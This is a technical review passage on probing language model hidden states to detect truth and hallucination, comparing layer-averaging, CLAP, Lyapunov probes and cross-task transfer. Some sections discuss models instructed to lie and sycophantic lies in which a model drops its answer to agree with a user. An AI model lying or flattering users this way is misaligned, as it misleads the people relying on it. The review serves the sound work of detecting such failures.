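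The researchers took the 100 features that pressure changed most at layer 19 and replaced their values with averages from runs without pressure. The wrong answer's probability fell by 21.9 points, but the right answer's rose by only 3.5. If the right answer had survived pressure intact and merely been outweighed, its probability should have risen more. However, some of the changed features track the answer letter, and replacing them with an average over questions erases any information they held about the right letter for a particular question.

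### Instructions to answer falsely

A direct instruction to lie more clearly separates what is true from what the model outputs. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of plain statements correctly under the neutral instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. For negated statements, accuracy fell from 94% to 32%, so the model followed the deceptive instruction less reliably.

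For each instruction and layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict the instructed output. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B under all three instructions. Under the deceptive instruction, the required output is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for the output becomes a probe for the truth if you reverse its sign. The probe's success therefore shows that the truth is still decodable from these states, but not whether the state at layer 14 represents the fact or the lie the model is about to tell.

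Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the output token. Part of their evidence is that a single plane at a middle layer predicts the instructed output under all three prompts. But if the same plane worked for every prompt, true statements would lie on one side of it under the honest instruction and on the other side under the deceptive one. The reversal would then already have happened by that layer, contrary to their conclusion. A probe trained on the honest runs and applied unchanged to the deceptive ones would show which side the statements are on.

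They also measured how far the average values of internal features differed between the honest and deceptive instructions, and found the largest shift in Llama at layers 10 to 16. These averages combine true and false statements. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones under the honest instruction, and the reverse under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of true and false statements, its average is 0.5 under both instructions, so this complete reversal would produce no shift. The measured shift probably reflects the instruction itself, which differs between the prompts for every statement. One of the most responsive features at layer 16 fits this reading, because it was active almost only under the honest instruction.

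### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tests letter counting with prompts that contain nothing misleading, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer is always 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

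Probes recovered the right count from the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. At the final token of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% at every layer. Some of the information apparently never reaches that token, which is a failure to transfer the count rather than a case of late layers overwriting it.

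The probe results also don't show whether the model had counted anything. The study trained a separate probe for each letter, and each probe could have read the count from a stored spelling of the word. Testing the "p" probe on prompts that ask about "a" would help check this. If it did equally well there, the word's state would contain the spelling rather than an answer to the question.

The evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the model's final answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the increase in this gap came from the last two layers, where the second-to-last MLP block added about 4 points, the last attention block about 9 and the last MLP block about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the increase, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP block.

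This gap can grow even if the right answer loses no probability. If the right answer stays at 25% while the wrong one rises from 25% to 55%, the gap grows by 30 points. The final gap also has to be positive, because the analysis includes only prompts that the model answered wrongly. The location of the increase does show that a preference for a default answer arrives very late, but overwriting also requires the right answer to lead at some earlier layer. Patching gives modest causal support for suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, restoring one late attention head to its output on the correct prompt lowered the recovery of the right answer by 10% to 15%.

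### Decoding by contrasting layers

Early exit helps when late layers do harm. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, is a 2023 method that rests on the opposite assumption, that later layers add factual knowledge. It favours tokens whose probability grows between an early layer and the last one:

score(v) = log p_final(v) − log p_early(v)

DoLa compares only tokens that are fairly likely at the last layer, so that a rare word can't be chosen just because its probability grew from almost zero. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" and ends with 50% for Sydney and 40% for Canberra. The best correction depends on how the model reached those probabilities across its layers.

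| Early layer | Growth of Sydney | Growth of Canberra | DoLa picks | Early exit picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney 60%, Canberra 10% | × 0.83 | × 4.0 | Canberra | Sydney |
| Sydney 10%, Canberra 60% | × 5.0 | × 0.67 | Sydney | Canberra |

In the first row, the relevant knowledge appears only in the late layers, and DoLa corrects the error. In the second row, the late layers have overwritten the right answer, and DoLa reinforces the mistake.

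*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) argues that intermediate layers are not consistently more or less truthful than the last layer. As evidence that a fixed contrast can make results worse, it cites a report that Mistral-7B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA fell from 53.8 to 42.9 with DoLa.

TRACE therefore chooses a correction for each question from the path of the candidate answers. It scores every candidate at every layer with the logit lens and estimates how many independent directions their relative scores move in:

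d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λ are the eigenvalues of a matrix that records how the candidates' scores vary together over the middle layers. If one pattern of preference only strengthens, weakens or reverses over those layers, d is 1. With two candidates, d is always 1. When d is 1, TRACE uses a ratio calculated from the model's weights to choose between mixing the final scores with a second set computed from several layers and using an early state instead. When d is high and the last layer's prediction is uncertain, TRACE can use the layer where the leading candidate is furthest ahead relative to the entropy.

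A small example shows why there is more than one kind of correction. Suppose the final scores of three candidates are (3, 2, 1) and a second reading gives (2, 3, 1). Any mixture with weight λ on the second reading is (3 − λ, 2 + λ, 1). The third candidate wins only if λ is both above 2 and below −1, which is impossible, so no mixture of these two readings can recover it if it is the right answer.

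Ranade reports improvements in all 45 combinations of 15 models and three benchmarks, with an average gain of 12.3 points in choosing the single right answer. The method needs a list of candidate answers, so the result doesn't directly cover free-form writing. It also uses no labels, so it selects layers by how decisive they are, and a decisive layer can be wrong.

The paper's examples show how hard it is to recognize overwriting. In one, the question, as the paper describes it, is whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. The candidate "yes" leads through most of the network until the last layers switch to "not both drinks". Ranade presents this switch as a loss of truth, but a gin and tonic is made with gin, so the late layers seem to have corrected an error.

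### When the later layers are right

Late correction is a normal part of how these models process text. For example, probes in early layers give reversed results on negated city sentences, but later layers take account of the "not". A researcher who treated the early reading as the model's real belief would mistake this correction for truth being overwritten.

The worked examples in Halawi and colleagues' study help when their labels are correct, and early exit loses some of that benefit. In GPT-J, early exit gained an average of 10.3 points with false examples and lost 1.5 with correct ones. Based on those averages, it helps overall only if more than about 13% of prompts contain false examples. This threshold is rough, given the standard errors, and would differ for other models.

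The same trade-off applies to user opinions, since users are sometimes right when the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that disabling their opinion heads did little harm to accuracy when the user gave no opinion and improved it when the user gave a false one. Neither test covers a user who corrects the model's mistake. If the same heads carry true opinions, disabling them would also make the model less likely to change its answer when a user corrects it.

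## Does reading many layers beat the best single layer?

When the test data resemble the training data, reading many layers instead of one can lower AUROC by about 0.02 or raise it by about 0.05. The gain is largest when each single-layer reading is weak, and there is almost none over a well-fitted probe on a well-chosen layer. Most of the evidence comes from the simplest way of combining layers, training a separate probe on each and averaging their scores.

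### Why averaging can help

A probe's signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between its average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If each group's scores follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(ratio/√2).

Averaging the scores of m equally good probes leaves the gap unchanged. The noise shrinks, but only to the extent that the probes make different errors. If the scores at any two layers have a correlation of r within each group, the variance of the average is (1 + (m − 1)r)/m times the variance at one layer. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows by a factor of

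√(m / (1 + (m − 1)r))

Combining 32 layers would multiply the ratio by 5.7 if their errors were independent, but would not improve it if their errors were identical. The table shows the AUROC from combining layers that each have a ratio of 1.5.

| Layers averaged | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.868 | 0.859 |
| 8 | 0.921 | 0.879 | 0.861 |
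| 32 | 0.930 | 0.881 | 0.862 |

At a correlation of 0.8, averaging 32 layers raises the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.881, and averaging eight provides most of that gain. High correlations are likely in practice because each hidden state contains most of what the earlier layers added.

Real layers vary in quality, and including a weak one can make the average worse. If two layers' scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, and the better layer has an AUROC of 0.856, averaging the two helps only if the other layer's AUROC is above 0.829.

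### Averaging one attention head per layer

Two studies from 2026 tested averaging over layers and disagree about whether to include every layer. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for including them all. They gave six models statements labelled true or false. In each layer, they trained a separate logistic regression probe on each attention head's output at the last token of the prompt, then kept the head with the highest training AUROC. The final score is the plain average of the selected probes' scores over all layers.

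They compared this average with the single layer that had the highest signal-to-noise ratio on the training data. They also learned weights for the layers by applying Fisher's covariance correction to the list of layer scores instead of to a hidden state. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Statements | One chosen layer | All layers, learned weights | All layers, equal weights |
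|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.8133 | 0.8306 | 0.8313 |
| TrueFalse | 0.9671 | 0.9746 | 0.9750 |
| HELM | 0.8444 | 0.8833 | 0.8845 |
| Average | 0.8749 | 0.8962 | 0.8969 |

The plain average beat the chosen layer in all 18 pairs of model and data set, by 0.006 to 0.052. The average signal-to-noise ratio rose by 11%, about as much as in the example with 32 layers and a correlation of 0.8. The gains from adding layers also diminished, as the formula predicts. In nine pairs that Guo and colleagues examined more closely, the AUROC rose as they increased the number of evenly spaced layers from two to eight, and using every layer did at least as well as using eight.

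Averaging the raw scores limits the harm from weak layers. A logistic probe's score estimates log-odds, so a probe that barely separates the two groups gives scores near zero and has little influence on the average. When Guo and colleagues rescaled every layer's scores to the same spread before averaging, the AUROC fell in most pairs, by up to 0.011.

### Why learned weights add so little

Learned weights can exploit differences between layers, such as a score that rises late in the network. Guo and colleagues prove that the most these weights could gain over equal ones is

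R² = χ² + (1 − t)² / (1 − θ)

R is the signal-to-noise ratio with the best weights divided by the ratio with equal weights. The other terms describe what the differences between layers contain:

- χ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the best score built from those differences alone, divided by that of the plain average.
- θ is the share of the plain average's noise variance that the differences can predict.
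- t is the share of the plain average's true–false gap that the same prediction accounts for.

For Llama-3.1-8B on the TrueFalse statements, χ is 1.02, so the differences alone separate true from false about as well as the average does. θ is 0.957, so subtracting the predictable part of the average would remove nearly all its noise. But t is 0.950, so the subtraction would remove nearly all the signal too. R is therefore only 1.05, whereas it would be 4.93 if t were 0.

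This matters for trajectory methods because it shows that changes between layers can be informative and still redundant. Guo and colleagues tested this by giving a classifier the slope, range and total variation of the scores across layers, along with their average. This raised the AUROC by at most 0.006 over the average alone. When a classifier received every layer's score and every difference between neighbouring layers, its AUROC was up to 0.010 lower than that of the average alone.

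Learned weights also need more data than a plain average. With 32 layers, Fisher's correction requires estimating 528 variances and covariances. When Guo and colleagues estimated them from a sixteenth of the training examples, the learned weights scored lower than the plain average in every pair, by 0.002 to 0.092.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both alternatives to averaging, though. Guo and colleagues chose the single layer and fitted the weights using scores on largely the same examples that had trained the probes. Those scores are inflated, especially when a probe overfits, so they are a poor guide to which layers to rely on. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, the five training folds led to five different choices of layer. Cross-validated scores would avoid the inflation. The study also doesn't report results for the oracle layer, so it shows only that averaging beats one way of choosing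 a layer and leaves open whether it beats the best layer.

The method also had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons with published detectors, but this result is harder to interpret. One competing probe scored 0.977 on TrueFalse with a Mistral model but 0.578 with Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests a problem with how it was set up. Six of the 24 comparisons test answer correctness, using TruthfulQA. There the average scored about 0.014 higher than a detector that learns to combine layers, but the study includes no matching single-layer test.

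### The mean-shift decomposition

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* examines what a single layer contains before combining layers. It uses Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three data sets that supply both correct and incorrect texts, and takes the full hidden state at the last token. The central quantity is the mean-difference direction, here called δ. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the nine model–data set pairs.

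| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions, Fisher's correction with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| All directions, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| All directions, logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Everything except δ | 0.499 |

Shrinkage moves the estimated covariance matrix toward that of uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, which reduces estimation error when there are thousands of coordinates.

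The last row would be close to 0.5 for almost any data, so it is weak evidence for the study's claim that δ is necessary for detection. Removing δ makes the two class averages equal, and logistic regression then fits its training data best with all weights at zero. This result reveals little about the other directions. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the second was useless by itself but improved the probe when added to the first.

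The other rows support the more modest claim that the mean difference provides about three quarters of the best probe's advantage over guessing, and that the rest depends on how well the probe handles noise in about 4,000 other directions. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of the penalized logistic regression in all nine pairs, so nonlinear structure seems to add nothing here. If estimation noise is the main obstacle, averaging probes from neighbouring layers should help a little, because the probes share a signal but make partly different errors.

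### Five selected layers or all of them

LayerMix, the study's own method, ranks all layers by cross-validation on the training data, trains a penalized logistic regression probe on each of the top five, and averages the probes' predicted probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, it chose layers 17 to 21, which include the oracle layer, 18.

| Layers used | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
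|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Five selected layers (LayerMix) | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

Averaging every layer did worse than the oracle layer on TruthfulQA but slightly better on FaithDial. This may be because TruthfulQA has more weak layers that can lower an equal-weight average. A probe a quarter of the way up the network trailed the oracle layer by 0.085 on TruthfulQA but by only 0.020 on the other two data sets.

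LayerMix matches the oracle layer without access to the evaluation data, which the study presents as its main contribution, but choosing a single layer by cross-validation also avoids using that data. In the study's ablation, one, three and ten layers each score 0.952, and five score 0.954. Most of LayerMix's 0.013 lead over the middle layer therefore comes from choosing the layers well, and very little from using more than one.

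In tests on instruction-tuned models, strengthening the penalty on the weights helped more than adding layers. The stronger penalty raised the oracle layer's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, and moving from that one layer to LayerMix added another 0.003. A multi-layer method can therefore seem to win by a wide margin just because the researchers gave the single-layer probe too weak a penalty.

### Why the two studies disagree about using every layer

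Using all layers gave a score 0.022 higher than using one chosen layer in HalluTracer, but 0.008 lower than using the oracle layer in the mean-shift study. The results differ partly because an oracle layer is harder to beat than one chosen on training data.

The studies also give their probes very different inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head outputs 128 numbers, while the hidden state has 4,096. The head's output contains only what that head gathered, but the hidden state is a running total, so a probe at layer 20 has access to most of what earlier heads added. Averaging heads across layers may partly rebuild what a single hidden state already contains.

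As a control, Guo and colleagues replaced the selected heads with full hidden states in five models and again averaged over all layers. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.005 on HaluEval2 and TrueFalse, but it rose by 0.018 to 0.023 on HELM, where averaging the heads had helped most. This pattern fits the idea that averaging helps more when the individual readings are weaker. So does their finding that, after averaging, a randomly chosen head in each layer came within 0.007 of the best heads.

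The control doesn't report the AUROC of a single layer's hidden state, which is needed to test the idea. For Llama-3.1-8B on HELM, the chosen head scored 0.856, the average over heads 0.888 and the average over hidden states 0.906. If a single hidden state scored 0.900, averaging over layers would add almost nothing, but if it scored 0.870, averaging would add about as much as it did for the heads.

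### Learning how to combine layers with CLAP

An alternative to averaging separate probes is to train one classifier on the hidden states of all layers together. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, CLAP. It takes the hidden state of the last response token at every layer and compresses each one to 128 numbers. A small transformer then processes the layers as a sequence, using attention to weight each layer, and a linear classifier predicts whether the answer is wrong.

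Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on answers that five models wrote themselves. With one answer per question, its average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.016 higher than that of the better of two last-layer probes. The last layer is a weak baseline, and *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found it 0.036 behind the oracle layer on average. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the best layer for a truth task was 64% to 80% of the way up in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, using that layer instead of the last one reduced the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. Moving a single probe to a better layer could therefore gain at least as much as CLAP did.

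CLAP's gains on familiar data don't seem to come from its attention mechanism. Suresh and colleagues also compressed each layer's hidden state, joined the results into one long vector and trained a linear classifier on it. With Llama-7B, this simpler method scored 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.820 and 0.866 for CLAP, with half as many parameters. They justify CLAP's attention mainly by its results on unfamiliar data.

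In the mean-shift study, CLAP averaged 0.928. LayerMix beat it in all nine pairs, and even the middle layer had a higher average. The researchers used CLAP's official code and the same hidden states as for LayerMix, but they ran CLAP with three-fold instead of five-fold cross-validation, so it trained on 67% of the examples rather than 80%.

The study's more important caveat is that CLAP and several other methods were designed for answers a model generates, not for texts supplied by a benchmark. ICR Probe, for example, averaged only 0.578 on supplied texts, far below the scores Zhang and colleagues had reported for it. The results therefore show that simple probes are enough for supplied texts, but they don't show how the methods rank on a model's own answers.

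### The larger gains claimed for Lyapunov Probes

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, claim larger benefits from using several layers. Their classifier takes hidden states from an early, a middle and a late layer and predicts whether the model can answer a question correctly. They also train it on inputs that they have disturbed, by changing words or adding random noise to the hidden states. The loss is

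L = L_BCE + λ · E[max(0, ∂V/∂δ)]

L_BCE is the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no label. V is the classifier's confidence, and δ here is the size of the disturbance, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and disturbed states. The second term penalizes any rise in confidence as the disturbance grows. It draws on Aleksandr Lyapunov's stability theory, in which a system is stable if it returns to its resting point after a small push.

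Luan and colleagues measure performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive examples, so these figures are not comparable with AUROCs. They report an average improvement of 6.2% over a standard probe across four language models and four question sets, but the average difference in their results table is 0.023, a relative improvement of about 3.4%. The gains on TriviaQA average 0.055, while nine of the 16 comparisons show a gain below 0.01 or a small loss.

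The standard probe follows *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, in which Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on layer 24 of every model they tested. They note that the choice of layer needs tuning. If Luan and colleagues kept layer 24 throughout, their baseline reads a fixed layer rather than the best one for each model.

They separately compare their probe with single-layer versions of it, and report that three layers beat the best single layer by 0.018 to 0.048. Their TriviaQA ablation lets readers check this against the standard probe.

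| Classifier | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.760 | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.633 |
| Lyapunov Probe, one layer | 0.773 | 0.822 | 0.776 | 0.605 |
| Three layers, no stability loss | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.742 | 0.625 |
| Full Lyapunov Probe | 0.831 | 0.865 | 0.795 | 0.655 |

In Falcon-7B, the single-layer version did worse than the standard probe, so the 0.050 gain from adding layers starts from an unusually low baseline. The full method beat the standard probe by 0.023 in that model. Across the four models, using three layers without the stability loss beat the standard probe by an average of 0.013, with better results in two models and slightly worse results in the other two. That small gain may not come from the extra layers, because the two classifiers also have different architectures and Luan and colleagues trained the three-layer one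 on disturbed inputs as well.

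## Do these methods hold up on new tasks and prompts?

A truth probe often fails when the task or prompt changes, even on the same model. If the researcher probed the wrong layer, switching to another should fix the failure. If the signal is weak at every layer, combining layers might fix it. If truth lies along a different direction in the new data, neither change will help, and the probe needs new training examples. Switching layers does work for negation. A probe trained on un-negated sentences about cities reverses its answers on negated sentences at some layers but classifies them correctly in the middle layers. Most of the other failures seem to come from a change in direction.

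### A new prompt

Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model whether a statement is correct turns the truth direction for simple facts by nearly a right angle. For sums and counting, the directions with and without the question were more alike, but only in the last layers. The wording of the question mattered much less, as probes trained with a "TRUE or FALSE" question pointed in much the same direction as probes trained with a yes-or-no question.

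When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:" after the statement, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with nonsense ("Green table running bright."), the direction moved away from it, though less than with a real question. The change therefore depends heavily on the cue to reply, which suggests that a probe at "Answer:" partly detects the model's upcoming reply. The researchers did not analyse the models' replies, so they can't confirm this.

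Probes trained on bare statements also scored lower when the prompt included the question. For plain and negated facts, the sharp drops occurred at particular layers, so choosing a better layer would avoid much of the loss. For the counting tasks, the drop was consistently large. Scores for the arithmetic probes fell less.

Adding a question to the prompt can also make tasks more alike. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to factual statements when the prompt had no question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when it had one. This may be because every task then ends in the same kind of decision, which a probe can read whatever the subject. That would make the probe more useful, but it would be harder to tell whether it detects a statement's truth or the model's tendency to output "True".

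### Harder versions of the same task

A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on statements about lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82 at the same layer, so the information was available at that layer, but mostly along a different direction from the one the first probe learned.

Checking two cities doesn't require counting, so the probe may have learned to detect whether both are in the country. That would be little use on longer lists. If four of the five cities are in Germany, "exactly 2" is false, even though more than two cities match.

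The best probe for five cities also falls well short of the near-perfect score for two. Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list and found that the AUROC fell at three cities but changed little with a fourth and fifth. The need to count therefore seems to matter more than the length. Retraining raises the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.82, so combining layers could help only with the remaining gap above 0.82.

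The results for arithmetic were similar. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. For the counting tasks, the researchers repeated the transfer tests at relative depths of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with five prompts, and transfer to the harder tasks stayed low. They found the same limit in all four models they tested, so the choice of layer 25 is unlikely to explain it.

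### A new data set

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and tested them on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER). They then trained probes on several data sets together and tested them on one they had left out. The table gives AUROCs for seven of their eight models, with the last two columns averaged over the three new data sets.

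| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA to new data | Joint training to new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |

Joint training made a large difference in every model except the GPT-2 ones. Those are the only models with fewer than a billion parameters and the only ones without instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the exception. New probes trained on each of the other data sets worked well in most cases, so the signal was not generally absent.

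The TruthfulQA probes did worst on HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to the angle between the probes' directions, whose cosine was only 0.08 in absolute value. But a small cosine doesn't show that two probes have nothing in common. The lowest AUROC, 0.18, is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so that probe's scores were informative about HaluEval but had the wrong sign.

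*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* also compared directions from TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues. The average cosine between directions from different data sets was about 0.12, while directions from two halves of TruthfulQA, split by question category, had a cosine of 0.85. The paper concludes that different types of hallucination have different directions, and that artefacts such as formatting are not the main cause of the low cosine. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because both halves of TruthfulQA have the same format. Rewriting the dialogues in TruthfulQA's format would be a better test.

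The choice of layer does not explain these differences. In Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 was the best layer for all three data sets, yet the average cosine there was even lower, at 0.10.

The study then adapted its probes using 500 labelled examples from the new data set. In Mistral-7B, the average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on the target data. When TruthfulQA was the target, the adapted probes scored 0.694 and 0.716. Cho and colleagues reached 0.894 in Qwen2-7B with a probe trained from scratch on 400 TruthfulQA labels. The models and procedures differ, but the comparison suggests that training a new probe may work better than adapting an old one.

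These methods sometimes transfer between similar tasks. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction from 50 science questions and used it to choose between candidate answers. The direction also worked on related MMLU subjects, where it beat the model's own choices by 6 to 20 percentage points, but it did not work on TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets together does not guarantee transfer either. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two question sets and tested them on a third, using Gemma 3 12B. Neither the paper's own method nor a linear probe transferred robustly to the third set.

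### Supplied answers and the model's own

Users usually want to check answers the model wrote, not ones supplied by a benchmark. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* compared the two in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The best layer scored 0.943 on supplied pairs, but the mean-difference direction learned from those pairs scored only 0.477 on 817 answers the model wrote. With that many answers, the standard error is about 0.02, so the second score is indistinguishable from guessing.

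One possible reason is that supplied answers differ in how likely the model is to produce them as well as in whether they are right, and the probe could use either difference. When the model writes the answers itself, all of them are likely, so likelihood becomes a much weaker clue. The pilot covers one model and one data set and does not test this explanation.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (January 2026) trained their predictor on the model's own answers from the start. Their method uses a single middle layer, unlike the method of the same name tested in PARALLAX, which takes differences between four layers. A small transformer takes the hidden states of all the question's tokens at the middle layer and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. A second version also includes the answer's tokens. GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference.

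For the transfer tests, Bhatnagar and colleagues always used layer 19 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained on one of four question sets and tested on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 with the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included. When they trained and tested on the same set and chose the best layer each time, AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.87 with the question alone and from 0.87 to 0.94 with the answer included.

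These results are much better than the near-random ones above, and they require only one layer. But three of the four sets contain short, open factual questions, so many of the tests involve only a modest change. The version that uses the question alone has no answer to judge, so it must predict whether the model is likely to know the answer. Signs of a hard question may carry over between data sets more easily than a direction for truth does.

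### One truth direction, many, or a spectrum

Bürger and colleagues argued for a general truth direction that works across topics and on both plain and negated sentences. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether models had answered correctly on seven data sets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred among the general-knowledge sets but mostly failed between these and the more specialized ones. Results were similar at the last layer and at three quarters of the depth.

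Their strongest evidence comes from combining probes. For each task, they used that task's labels to search for the best weighted sum of the six probes trained on the other tasks. This combined probe was still worse than a probe trained directly on the task. A more flexible classifier, with 16 small networks and a rule for choosing among them, did no better on a new task than a linear probe trained on the same six data sets.

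In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that general and specific directions coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but the same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them.

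They then removed the directions shared between domains from the hidden states and trained new probes on what was left. These probes could still separate true from false in their own domain but performed close to chance in others. This is direct evidence for domain-specific directions, but the evidence for a general direction is harder to interpret, because one direction can separate true from false in two domains that have no signal in common. For example, if truth lies along the first coordinate in one domain and along the second in another, the direction (1, 1) works in both. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving hidden states along specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers in most cases, while moving them along the general direction reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for these results.

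Ying and colleagues also criticize the use of ordinary cosines to compare probes. Most of the 8,192 coordinates in their data hardly vary, so differences between probes along them have little effect on the scores. For two probe directions a and b, they propose

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98. In one of the actual comparisons, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts although the ordinary cosine was near zero.

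The new measure explains 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because if a probe trained on the target data is nearly perfect, any other probe whose scores closely follow it must also do well. The measure summarizes transfer well, but it doesn't explain why two tasks share a signal. It does weaken arguments based on small cosines, including those of Azizian and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues, though it doesn't affect the measured drops in AUROC.

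The two positions also agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven data sets did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. Performance dropped sharply when they left the target task out of training. Ying and colleagues' joint probe likewise succeeded because it was trained on every domain in the test. So a single direction can often work for many tasks included in training, but it may not work for a new one. Cho and colleagues had better results on left-out data sets, perhaps because they used supplied answers and no mathematics.

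Post-training can change which tasks share a direction. Probes trained on factual and other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probes transferred better in the base models at every layer, so the choice of layer does not explain the difference.

Poor transfer also makes it hard to set a threshold for accepting answers. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task. Their ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and more than 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious calibration method cut the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of right answers.

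### Detectors that recognize the task

Some apparent signals of truth actually indicate which task a text came from. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, a benchmark of responses based on supplied material that covers question answering, summarization and turning structured data into text. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the data-to-text responses contained hallucinations, compared with 52% and 46% for the other two tasks.

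A rule that calls every data-to-text response a hallucination and every other response correct reached an AUROC of 0.712 without examining any answers. ReDeEP, a leading detector that combines measurements from attention heads and MLP blocks, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. Within single tasks, the 0.733 version scored 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text. A linear probe could identify the data-to-text prompts perfectly from the last layer, probably because of their distinctive data format. A classifier with access to more layers would have at least as much opportunity to use that clue.

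The size of the problem depends on the detector. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses one model's hidden states to judge text from other models. Its probe scored 0.894 on the pooled RAGTruth tasks and 0.859 when the researchers scored each task separately and took the average, so pooling inflated the result by only 0.035. The probe also transferred to HaluEval's questions, with AUROCs between 0.837 and 0.943, but it transferred less well to the dialogues and summaries.

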